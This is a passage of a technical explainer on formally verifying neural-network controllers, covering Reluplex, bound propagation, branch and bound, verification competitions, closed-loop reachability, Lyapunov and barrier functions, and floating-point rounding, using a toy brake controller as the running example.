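To prove the braking rule, a verifier searches for an input that breaks it, meaning a closing speed of at least 6 and a gap of at most 5 for which the command is below 3. If it shows that no such input exists, the rule holds. This is a narrower task than listing every region, because the verifier can discard a large part of the input range once it has shown that the command there can't fall below 3, without working out what the command is.

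### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex, the 2017 verifier by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. A network's weights and biases fit that form, and so does the braking rule, but a ReLU doesn't. Reluplex delays splitting ReLUs into separate "on" and "off" cases, because splitting every unit could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases for an ACAS Xu network. It gives each unit two variables, the weighted sum before the ReLU and the value after it, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU.

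Take the faulty brake controller (b = 41) with a gap of 3 and a closing speed of 8, so that u = 4 − 4h3 + 4h4. In outline, a search for a command of at most 2 could run like this:

1. Start at a temperature of 20. Both h3 and h4 are 0, and u is 4, which is too high.
2. Set u to 2. To keep the equation for u true, raise the value of h3 to 0.5.
3. Now h3 is inconsistent, because its sum is −20 and its value is 0.5. Repair it by raising the sum to 0.5, which moves the temperature to 40.5.
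4. At that temperature the sum for h4 is −0.5 and its value is 0, as it should be. Everything fits, so t = 40.5 is a violation.

The search never needed to split "on" and "off" into separate cases. Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times.

Two other techniques reduce the number of splits. In the first, Reluplex derives tighter limits for each variable as the search proceeds. If a unit's sum can no longer be negative, the unit must be on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. The second technique is conflict analysis. If the solver finds a contradiction after eight nested splits but the contradiction stems from the fifth, it can undo the last three at once.

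Reluplex solved all eight simple problems about two ACAS Xu networks within 93 seconds each, well under the four-hour limit. The best of five general-purpose solvers solved three of the problems, and two solved none. Reluplex took far longer on the ten safety properties, some of which are shown in the table.

| Situation and required advisory | Networks | Result | Total time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
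| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – | – |
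| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | violated | 11.1 hours | 116,697 |

Even a million and a half splits is negligible beside 2³⁰⁰. The deepest nesting for any property averaged 69 splits, in a network with 300 ReLUs. Simulations had already shown a mismatch between the network and the lookup table, which the violation in the last row confirmed, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network.

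The time a proof takes depends heavily on how much of the input space the property covers. Katz and colleagues also checked whether an advisory stays the same when every input can shift by up to δ from a given point. At one of their test points, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

### Intervals and straight lines

Most leading verifiers now begin with *bound propagation*. They take a whole set of inputs at once and calculate limits on the output of every unit in the network, ending with limits on the controller's command.

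The simplest limits are intervals. In the braking rule for temperatures up to 40 degrees, v is between 6 and 10, d between 0 and 5, and t between 0 and 40. The sum for h1 lies between 3 and 12, so h1 does too. The sum for h2 lies between −1 and 8, so h2 lies between 0 and 8. The two temperature units are off. Since u = h1 − h2, the lowest possible command appears to be 3 − 8 = −5 and the highest 12 − 0 = 12. The rule requires a command of at least 3, so this interval can't show whether the rule holds.

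The interval is so wide because the calculation treats h1 and h2 as independent. For h1 to be 3, v − d must be 1, and for h2 to be 8, v − d must be 10. Splitting on h2 doesn't cure this if the tool still uses plain intervals: with h2 on, it gets a range from −4 to 12. The cure is to split and also keep the linear formulas:

- If h2 is on, u = (v − d + 2) − (v − d − 2) = 4.
- If h2 is off, v − d is at most 2, and u = v − d + 2 lies between 3 and 4.

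The command therefore lies between 3 and 4, which proves the rule. Both versions of the controller pass this test because the fault in the version with b = 41 appears only above 40 degrees.

This split is cheap, but every undecided unit can double the number of cases. CROWN, a 2018 method on which many later tools build, gets by without splitting. It encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. The sum for h2, written s, runs from −1 to 8, and over that range the ReLU never rises above the line that joins its two end points:

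h2 ≤ (8/9)(s + 1).

Substituting this into u = h1 − h2, with s = v − d − 2, gives

u ≥ (v − d + 2) − (8/9)(v − d − 1).

The right-hand side is smallest when v − d = 1, where it equals 3, so one pass with straight lines proves the rule. One pass is enough because the formulas for h1 and h2 still share the term v − d, and most of it cancels.

The line below the ReLU can have any slope α between 0 and 1, which gives the bound h2 ≥ αs. With α = 0, the upper limit on the command is 12, and with α = 1 it is 4. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for slopes that tighten the limits, using the same kind of gradient calculation that trains networks. A poor slope makes the limits looser but never wrong, so the search can't produce a false proof.

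### Branch and bound

Straight lines are not enough to prove the rule for every temperature from 0 to 50. In the sound controller (b = 40), h3 and h4 are always equal and cancel, but the straight-line method encloses each separately, so it can't use this fact. Even with the best slope, it can only show that the command is at least −29.

*Branch and bound* splits the problem when the limits are too loose, then calculates new limits for each part. It works like this on the sound controller:

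1. Calculate limits for the whole range. The lower limit is −29, which is too low.
2. Pick an undecided unit, here h3, and split on it. This gives one problem with t up to 40 and one with t from 40 to 50.
3. In the first problem, h3 and h4 are both off, and the lower limit is 3.
4. In the second, both are on. Their formulas are now exact and cancel, so the lower limit is again 3.

The tool proves the rule for all temperatures by checking two cases, without splitting on h2. The split on h3 also settles h4, as a few splits in Reluplex often settled the remaining units.

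With b = 41, the colder half passes in the same way, but in the warmer half the lower limit is −1. The tool then runs the network on the input where the limit is lowest, for instance v = 6, d = 5 and t = 50. The command there is −1, so this input is a counterexample and the rule is false. If the command had been 3 or more, the limit would have been too low, and the tool would have had to split again.

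Alpha-beta-CROWN, which has won VNN-COMP every year from 2021, combines these steps. The "beta" refers to a method for including the conditions from splits, such as t ≥ 40, in the straight-line calculation. The work is mostly multiplying tables of numbers, so a graphics processor can calculate limits for many subproblems at once. The tool can split on ReLUs or on input ranges, and it passes some problems with small networks to a conventional optimisation solver.

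In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues recently extended the tool to cut away parts of a subproblem using linear conditions. Kaulen and colleagues report that this can reduce both the size of the problem and the running time by more than half when proving that a learned controller is stable. NeuralSAT, another leading tool, combines bounds with conflict analysis, so the solver techniques of 2017 are still in use.

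### Hard in theory, often manageable in practice

No known verifier is fast on every network, and a proof by Katz and colleagues gives reason to doubt that one exists. They showed that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is *NP-complete*. This means that a proposed violation can be checked quickly, but a method that always found one quickly could also be used to solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

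Their proof turns such a problem into a network. In the version known as 3-SAT, the problem is a puzzle made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", all of which must be true at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU is enough to evaluate this clause:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

If at least one of the three terms is true, the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. Otherwise, the ReLU outputs 1 and y is 0. The network adds up the y values of all n clauses, so it can output n exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could quickly prove that the output is always below n would therefore also prove that the puzzle has no solution.

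The construction also has to stop the inputs from taking values such as 0.5. The condition that Katz and colleagues print for this doesn't work. It requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for a small ε, but the expression equals 0 at x = 0.5, so that value is allowed. The theorem still holds, because the condition can be replaced with x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, used in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, which is true only when x is 0 or 1.

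NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and training isn't meant to produce networks that encode logic puzzles. Even networks that do can be solvable in practice at moderate sizes. One VNN-COMP benchmark, SAT ReLU, has 100 such networks, built from random puzzles with 2 to 100 variables. In 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a tool called CORA solved all 100, while two other established tools solved 59 and 44.

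The difficulty of a proof depends on how a network is written as well as on what it does. Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it behaves identically but has more undecided ReLUs. The Relusplitter benchmark takes its test problems from existing benchmarks, including ACAS Xu. In 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 78 percent of it, and no other tool solved more than 35 percent. A designer who wants a proof therefore has a reason to choose the easiest to verify among equally good networks.

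Engineers can now run such proofs from commercial software. MathWorks has included a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, with its deep-learning toolbox since the first release of 2026.

### What the competitions show

VNN-COMP 2025 ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted to include. It also had 9 extended benchmarks. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points. Alpha-beta-CROWN came first with 1,567 points out of 1,600, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430 and PyRAT with 1,228.

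Alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving the property in 139 and finding violations in 47. PyRAT solved all but one. The set includes the problems that Reluplex could not finish in 2017. Faster hardware accounts for part of this progress, since many of the tools use graphics processors, but nnenum ran on ordinary processors.

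The results on other benchmarks don't follow the size of the network:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| VGGNet16, image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |
| NN4Sys, databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet, image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
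| CIFAR-100, image classifier | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| Vision transformers | up to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |

On VGGNet16, the largest network, nnenum solved 83 percent and PyRAT 78 percent. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters but were much harder. Transformers multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input, and they contain other curved functions that two straight lines enclose less tightly than they enclose a ReLU.

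These percentages don't estimate how often verification would succeed on a new network. The transformer benchmark excludes problems that a simple bound method could already prove and those where a standard attack found a violation. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed at least seven of the 25 benchmarks, including the last three in the table. This may widen the tool's lead but probably doesn't explain it, since the tool also did well on many benchmarks that other groups proposed.

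One of the team's benchmarks, SoundnessBench, tests the verifiers. Every problem in it has a violation, so any reported proof is wrong, and ordinary attacks tend to miss these violations. Alpha-beta-CROWN found all 50 violations, whereas NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 proofs and CORA 18. To catch such errors, Kaulen and colleagues would eventually like to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

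*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the next round, which had 13 ranked tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. The organisers presented the results in Lisbon in July 2026. Alpha-beta-CROWN won again, PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT came fourth.

Vibecheck, the newcomer in second place, combines most of the methods described above. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Its result suggests that the main techniques are now understood well enough to rebuild quickly. Independently checkable proofs are more valuable when a verifier is built this way, because people may not have examined all of its code closely.

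SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, came ninth. It searches for violations, then tries straight-line bounds, and stops if they are too loose. It entered all the benchmarks and ranked above nnenum, which can solve every ACAS Xu problem but entered only some of the benchmarks.

The 2026 round also introduced a specification format in which one property can refer to several networks or to several runs of the same network. Engineers can use it to directly state the two-copy comparisons that test whether cabin temperature affects the brakes. Two of the new benchmarks apply this kind of property to ACAS Xu networks.

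### Verified networks and deployed ones

The VNN-COMP website cites vision-language-action models as one reason verification matters for robotics. These models take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. OpenVLA, an openly available example from 2024, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many as VGGNet16. The benchmark lists for 2025 and 2026 include no vision-language-action model, so neither competition offers a formal result on one.

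The gap is larger than a factor of 50, because each VGGNet16 proof shows only that one photograph keeps its label under small changes, in some cases to a single pixel. A comparable result for a robot would cover one camera image and one instruction, but a useful safety rule has to cover every scene in which, say, a person stands within reach of the arm.

The networks with proofs over wide ranges of situations are much smaller. The ACAS Xu networks have 13,000 parameters each, and their properties cover large parts of the input space. In another benchmark, cersyve, verification tools must determine whether a safety condition holds in every state of a simulated control task. Its networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 12 cersyve problems in 2025, NeuralSAT solved 10 and PyRAT solved 8.

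Vision-language-action models also consist largely of transformers, the architecture on which verifiers do worst. To make verification feasible, the transformer benchmark uses networks with only two or three layers and replaces one standard component with a simpler one. Even so, the best tool left more than a third of the benchmark's problems unsolved. OpenVLA is about 90,000 times as large as the bigger of these networks.

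For a robot of this kind, formal proof is realistic only for smaller parts, such as a compact network that turns a planned movement into motor commands. A proof about that part would not show whether the large model had planned a sensible movement.

### What a probabilistic guarantee replaces

When a proof is infeasible, a verifier can give a probabilistic result instead. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, includes a method based on *conformal prediction*, which scales better to large networks because it only runs them on samples.

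Suppose an engineer randomly collects 999 driving situations with a high closing speed and a small gap, and records how far the command falls short of 3 in each. She sorts the shortfalls from smallest to largest. The shortfall in a new situation from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order, so the chance that it exceeds the 990th is at most 10 in 1,000. If the 990th shortfall is zero, the braking rule has at least a 99 percent chance of holding in the new situation. In general, with n samples, the probability that a new value is no larger than the k-th smallest is at least k/(n + 1). The argument works for a network of any size or design.

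This can replace a rough impression from testing with a definite number, which may be all an engineer needs to predict how often a part will fail. It doesn't replace a proof of the braking rule. Like the sampled safe boxes that ε-ProVe lists, it allows a share of violations, and it applies only if future situations resemble the sample. If all 999 situations come from a cool spring, the faulty controller can pass with no shortfalls and still release the brakes in the first heatwave. The guarantee also doesn't hold if someone chooses the inputs deliberately.

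The competition results show why the two kinds of answer need separate labels. On the 200 CIFAR-100 problems in 2025, NNV reported 190 properties as proved, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 100 and found 29 violations. Since 190 and 29 add up to 219, the two tools must contradict each other on at least 19 problems. NNV came first on this benchmark under the strict scoring rule. A second rule tolerates tiny rounding differences when checking a violation, and under that rule 19 of NNV's answers counted as wrong and its score fell to −1,140 points.

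NNV uses several methods, and Kaulen and colleagues don't say which produced the wrong answers, so conformal prediction may not have caused all of them. On an object-detection benchmark, NNV reported 71 of 72 properties as proved, ten more than alpha-beta-CROWN, and no other tool contradicted it. Those answers may all be correct, but if they rest on samples, they aren't proofs, even though no counterexample is known.

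## What can be proved once the controller acts on a physical system?

Proofs about the closed loop, meaning the network and the physical system it controls, take two main forms. Reachability analysis encloses every state the system can enter over a fixed period, usually a few seconds. The other form shows that the system can never leave a safe set of states, however long it runs, but somebody has to find that set first. Existing tools can do both for small networks, provided the equations for the physical system are right.

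### Obeying the braking rule and crashing anyway

Suppose the sound brake controller (b = 40) is in a car behind another that keeps a constant speed. The gap d is in metres, the closing speed v in metres per second, and the command u is a deceleration in metres per second squared. The controller reads its sensors every half second and holds its command in between. In that time the gap changes from d to d − v/2 + u/8, and the closing speed from v to v − u/2. With a gap of 10 and a closing speed of 8, this happens:

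| Time (s) | Gap | Closing speed | Command | Braking rule (u ≥ 3 if v ≥ 6 and d ≤ 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | does not apply |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 4 | does not apply |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | 6 | 4 | satisfied |
| 1.5 | 0 | 4 | – | collision |

Full braking from the start would have stopped the car in 8 metres, with 2 to spare. The controller never breaks the braking rule, but it starts braking half a second too late. An engineer could write a stricter rule, but would have to work out the car's motion to know how strict it must be.

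Researchers proved several properties of the commands that the ACAS Xu networks give to aircraft, but Bak and Tran still found near mid-air collisions when they added the aircraft's motion. A closed-loop specification therefore refers to states of the physical system, called the plant. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) defines a trajectory as the sequence of states that follows from one starting state, and expresses the safety requirement as a set of unsafe states. The system is safe if no trajectory from the permitted starting states enters that set.

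### One step of reachability analysis

Simulation follows one trajectory at a time. Reachability analysis follows all of them together by repeating a short procedure:

1. Enclose the possible states at the moment when the controller reads its sensors.
2. Use bound propagation to enclose the commands that the network can give in those states.
3. Enclose every state that the plant's differential equation can produce from those states and commands until the next reading, including the states in between.
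4. If the result contains an unsafe state, stop without a proof. Otherwise, go back to the first step with the states at the end of the interval.

Every enclosure is an over-approximation, and each round starts from the previous round's result, so errors can build up. For example, suppose the same car starts with a gap of 9 to 10 metres and a closing speed of 4 to 5. The table compares the true ranges with those from a simple tool that stores only one interval for each variable.

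| Time (s) | True gap | Computed gap | True closing speed | Computed closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 10 | 9 to 10 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 to 8 | 6.5 to 8 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| 1.0 | 4.06 to 6 | 4 to 6.06 | 4 to 5 | 3.75 to 5 |
| 1.5 | 2.02 to 4 | 1.5 to 4.56 | 3.41 to 4 | 2.25 to 5 |
| 2.0 | 0.74 to 2.25 | −1 to 3.94 | 1.71 to 3 | 0.25 to 5 |

After two seconds the computed range for the gap includes −1, so the tool can't rule out a collision. The actual gap never falls below about 20 centimetres. The tool treats related values as independent, as plain interval analysis does inside a network. It therefore combines the smallest gap with the highest closing speed and the weakest braking, even though this controller brakes hard when the gap is small and the closing speed is high.

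Better tools keep some of the connection between the variables. CROWN-Reach, which extends alpha-beta-CROWN to closed loops, bounds the network's command above and below with linear formulas and combines them with a *Taylor model* of the plant, which is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the remaining error. Tools can also split the starting set, as in branch and bound, but this takes more computation.

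Frequent control steps tend to make a proof harder, because the tool has to enclose the network's behaviour more often over the same period. In CartPole, a benchmark in which a cart balances a pole, the network acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 times. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this is why most tools fail on it. CORA produced the only proof, for a starting set 40 percent as wide as the original in each of four variables, which is less than 3 percent of the original volume. Frequent control can still be safer. If the brake controller in the crash above had adjusted its command continuously, the car would have hit the other at about 2 metres per second instead of 4.

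### Five seconds of cruise control

The adaptive cruise benchmark of ARCH-COMP 2026 shows what a successful proof covers. Its network is the cruise controller described earlier, which acts every tenth of a second and has five layers of 20 neurons. The plant model has six variables: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. For each car, the model is

position′ = v, v′ = a, a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²,

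where the prime means the rate of change, c is the commanded acceleration and the last term represents air drag. A car therefore takes a moment to respond to a command, which a check of the network alone would ignore.

The lead car suddenly brakes with a constant command of −2. The tools must prove that for the next 5 seconds the distance between the cars never falls below 10 + 1.4v, where v is the speed of the following car. The starting ranges are:

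| Variable | Lead car | Following car |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Acceleration | 0 | 0 |

All four tools in the competition proved this. Immrax took 0.1 seconds, JuliaReach 0.5, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and CORA 3.2. The proofs were quick partly because the cars start with a wide safety margin. They are at least 79 metres apart, and the required distance at that point is at most about 52 metres.

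The proof covers infinitely many starting states but only one manoeuvre. It doesn't apply if the lead car brakes harder or the following car starts at 35 metres per second. It also covers only the first 5 seconds, and the lead car is still slowing down at the end of that period.

### The other benchmarks in ARCH-COMP 2026

The competition had 12 benchmarks, all with small networks of at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The networks have at most 12 inputs and 6 outputs, counting the nine advisory scores in an aircraft benchmark as one command. The table gives selected results, with times in seconds. A dash means the tool has no entry in the results.

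| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | no answer | – |
| Airplane | violated, 7 | violated, 6 | violated, 2 | – |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4 | proved, 0.6 | proved, 4 | violated, 0.03 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | no answer | proved, 67 | proved, 825 | – |
| Spacecraft docking | no answer | – | no answer | – |

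The quadrotor has to climb to a given height and stay there. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour to prove this because it divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces, whereas CORA proved it in 33 seconds using more flexible sets. JuliaReach could prove it only for a smaller starting set, with ranges a hundredth as wide in each of six variables. Simulations suggested that the controller also works on the full set.

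Proving a violation is easier than proving safety because one trajectory is enough. In the airplane benchmark, three tools found an initial state from which the aircraft leaves the permitted states. Because simulations have numerical errors, CORA confirms the violation by repeating the simulated run with reachability analysis.

No tool has solved the full spacecraft benchmark, in which a small craft approaches another and must keep its speed below a limit that falls as the two get closer. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit, and in CORA's analysis the reachable set also grew out of control. Both problems are harder to tolerate because the craft may start close to the limit. In the worst case it starts at 0.396 metres per second, less than 2 percent below the limit of 0.403. JuliaReach solved an easier version with half the range of starting speeds in each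 direction.

The aircraft benchmark, VerticalCAS, shows that a verdict can depend heavily on the plant's response. Its networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot then chooses an acceleration from a short list. CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed two fixed habits, in which the pilot always chooses either the middle value or the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. With the same networks and a starting vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second, the aircraft stays at least 100 feet from the intruder's height for ten seconds under the first habit but not under the second. A proof for one habit doesn't cover a pilot who varies the choice from one second to the next.

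Immrax's result for the single pendulum differs from that of three other tools because immrax analyses a different system. In the benchmark, the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. The other tools proved that this system reaches its target range in time. Immrax assumes continuous feedback, in which the command follows the state without delay, and the pendulum then fails to reach the range in time from one corner of the starting set. Immrax's proofs, including the one for cruise control, rest on the same assumption, so they don't directly cover a controller that updates at intervals.

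All 12 benchmarks also ran on the same hardware in 2025, and the verdicts are essentially unchanged. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers rewrote part of the software.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The training method can matter as much as the verification tool. In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal after six seconds. The organisers provide two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights using single states. The other comes from a training program that represented uncertainty about the state as a set and adjusted the weights using the whole set. This penalises a network whose commands vary widely between neighbouring states.

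| Tool | Ordinary controller (s) | Robustly trained controller (s) |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 | 2.3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 | 22 |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 |
| immrax | no proof | 33 |

CORA was about 180 times as fast on the robustly trained controller as on the other, and two tools succeeded only on the robustly trained one. Both controllers satisfy the specification, but this is easier for the tools to prove for the robustly trained one.

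*Certified training* uses the verifier's bounds during training. For a condition F(x) > 0, the training program divides the states into boxes and calculates a guaranteed lower bound on F in each box. A negative bound adds to the loss, so training pushes it upwards. If a bound stays below zero, the program splits the box and continues. A more common method searches for individual states that violate the condition, called counterexamples, and adds them to the training data. Li and colleagues report that, for a model of a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, certified training produced a controller that could be verified five times as fast as one trained on counterexamples.

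### Lyapunov functions

Running a reachability tool for longer usually can't extend a 5-second proof to an hour-long journey, because the enclosures become too loose. A proof without a time limit uses induction. If a set contains every starting state, and one step from anywhere in the set always leads back into it, the system can never leave. Control engineers call such a set *forward invariant*. Induction reduces a claim about endless trajectories to a claim about one step, which a network verifier can check.

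A Lyapunov function V provides such a set, and also shows that the system settles at a target. It gives every state a number, like an energy, that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If g(x) is the state that follows x under the controller, V must satisfy

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, V loses at least a tenth of its value at each step, and less than 0.003 percent of it remains after 100 steps.

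Take a plant with a single state x that drifts away from its target, 0, by 20 percent per step, so that the next state is 1.2x + u. A network has learned the command u = −0.7x, but the actuator can only deliver values between −1 and 1. An engineer tries V(x) = x²:

| State x | Command u | Next state | V before | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −1 | 2.6 | 9 | 6.76 |
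| 6 | −1 | 6.2 | 36 | 38.44 |

The condition holds at 1 and 3 but fails at 6, where the actuator is too weak to bring the state back. The engineer can still prove a local result for all states with V below 9, which are those with x between −3 and 3. Every such state moves to one with a smaller V, so the state stays in this range and approaches zero.

Alpha-beta-CROWN can only check conditions over a box B, and the set of states with V below some level ρ is usually curved. Li and colleagues solve this by asking the verifier to prove that, for every x in B, at least one of two things holds:

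- V(x) is at least ρ, so the state lies outside the set;
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) is still in B.

In the example, verification succeeds with ρ = 9 and a box from −10 to 10, but it would fail if V had to decrease everywhere in the box.

The conditions are slightly different for a plant that moves continuously. V must fall at a rate of at least κV, and the motion must not point outwards at the edges of the box. Li and colleagues exclude a small area around the target, where the check is difficult because V and its rate of change are both close to zero. The proof then guarantees that the system enters this area and stays there, but not that it settles exactly on the target. Li and colleagues show how to set up this check for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test system.

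The method also allows for disturbances. Suppose wind can add at most ν to V at each step. A system at the edge of the set then moves to a state where V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + ν, which does not exceed ρ if ν ≤ κρ. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 9, the wind may add up to 0.9 to V per step. The bound on the wind must be known in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if a gust exceeds it.

### Barrier functions

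A barrier function provides safety without requiring the system to settle anywhere. It is a function h that is zero or positive on a chosen set of safe states and negative outside it. The condition on the controlled system is

h′ ≥ −αh wherever h ≥ 0,

for some positive number α. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all.

For the brake example, a natural choice is h = d − v²/8, the gap that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. The gap shrinks at rate v, and the stopping distance v²/8 shrinks at rate uv/4, so

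h′ = −v(1 − u/4).

With full braking, h stays constant. At a gap of 8 and a closing speed of 8, h is zero, so only full braking is safe. The controller commands braking of 2, which makes h fall at a rate of 4, and no choice of α makes that rate permissible. Checking this one state is enough to find the fault that caused the crash. In the crash, h started at 2 and had fallen to −2 half a second later, when even full braking could no longer prevent a collision.

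The condition for a *control barrier function* is weaker. In every safe state, at least one available command must keep h from falling too fast. The function h = d − v²/8 qualifies because full braking is always available. This proves that a safe controller exists, but it does not prove that the network is safe.

With either kind of function, a failed check may mean only that the engineer chose a poor V or h. A network can learn the function alongside the controller, and the verifier then has to analyse both together. Li and colleagues explain how to do this with alpha-beta-CROWN in a tutorial, but it gives no measured results for barrier functions.

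### VerSAILLE: from a safe envelope to a property of the network

Control engineers have already proved safety for many systems without neural networks. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that transfers such a proof to a learned controller. The original proof is about a *control envelope*, a rule that specifies which commands are allowed in each state. It is written in differential dynamic logic, a language for describing programs that interact with systems governed by differential equations.

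*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) illustrates the steps with a simple example. A car's position p must stay positive. Its controller sets the velocity v directly and acts at least once every T seconds.

1. An engineer proposes the envelope p + Tv > 0. Under this rule, the car can't reach zero before the controller acts again.
2. The engineer uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, to show that any controller within the envelope keeps p positive forever. The proof is by induction, with p > 0 as the invariant.
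3. A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a test of a single command.
4. A network verifier checks that whenever p > 0, the network's output v satisfies p + Tv > 0.

If T is half a second and p is 3, the network must choose a velocity above −6. Like the braking rule, this is an open-loop property, but its limit comes from the physics. Teuber and colleagues proved that if a sound verifier confirms the property for every state in the invariant, the envelope's guarantee also holds for the network, without a time limit. The theorem assumes that the plant follows the model and that the controller acts at least every T seconds. Engineers usually also restrict the guarantee to the input ranges on which the network was trained.

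For realistic physical systems, the property to be proved contains nonlinear terms, such as a stopping distance that depends on the square of the speed. Ordinary network verifiers can't handle these terms. Teuber and colleagues' tool, N³V, bounds them above and below with linear functions and splits the problem into pieces for an existing verifier. When the verifier reports a possible violation, N³V checks the original nonlinear condition in the surrounding region where the network is a single linear function. This removes false alarms and makes the method complete for ReLU networks.

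Teuber and colleagues first tried it on a cruise controller with four layers of 64 ReLUs, which follows a car moving at constant speed. About 3 percent of the inputs led to unsafe commands, some of which caused crashes in simulation. They retrained the network twice, starting roughly 13 percent of the training runs in the unsafe regions that N³V had found. The new network was safe for trips of any length, except at distances below 0.08, where it would need a backup controller that brakes. Only one closed-loop tool from the 2022 competition proved anything about the cruise task, and it took 711 seconds to prove 0.1 seconds of safety for 0.009 percent of the states. The competition tools were designed for small sets of starting states and short periods, so the comparison mainly shows that they solve a different problem.

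The results for collision avoidance were worse. Teuber and colleagues analysed eight networks for vertical advisories, each with 270 ReLUs, using an envelope that Mitsch, Platzer and others had proved safe. They assumed that the intruder flies level and ignored "clear of conflict" advisories. Two networks passed, in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed, with 5,259 to 49,428 unsafe regions each. In one case the network issued a descend advisory to a climbing aircraft, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. Even the two networks that passed had violations when the intruder was climbing or descending.

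Prebet and colleagues applied the approach to driving on a single motorway lane, where another car, ahead or behind, can change speed. Their envelope is safe for trips of any length and allows reaction time and braking force to vary within limits. They found many unsafe behaviours in two networks trained in the simulator supplied for the task, which they attribute partly to differences between the simulator and the written specification.

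A network whose commands leave the envelope isn't always dangerous. The verifier checks every state in the invariant, and the controlled system may never enter the states where the network's command is wrong. An envelope can also forbid safe commands, so engineers try to make it as permissive as they can while still proving it safe. They need a new envelope for each kind of plant, whereas a reachability tool needs only the plant's equations and a set of starting states.

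VerSAILLE also divides the argument between two programs. The theorem prover establishes that the envelope is safe, and the network verifier establishes that the network stays within it. *Vancomycert*, a 2026 case study of a drug-delivery controller, describes connecting the two as a central challenge, because the verifier's result must be reliable enough to use in the theorem prover's proof.

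## Does a proof about the network hold for the device that runs it?

A proof about the network doesn't automatically hold for the device. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but a chip rounds after almost every operation. For ordinarily trained networks, the resulting difference in output is usually tiny. It can become large if somebody chooses the weights to exploit the rounding, if engineers store the weights at lower precision after the proof, or if a memory fault changes them.

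### Rounding and the order of addition

Neural networks commonly use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. Suppose a unit adds 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and −0.5, in that order. The exact sum is 0.5, so its ReLU should be on. But near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect. The computed sum is therefore −0.5, which turns the ReLU off.

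| Order of addition | After two terms | After three terms | Final sum | ReLU output |
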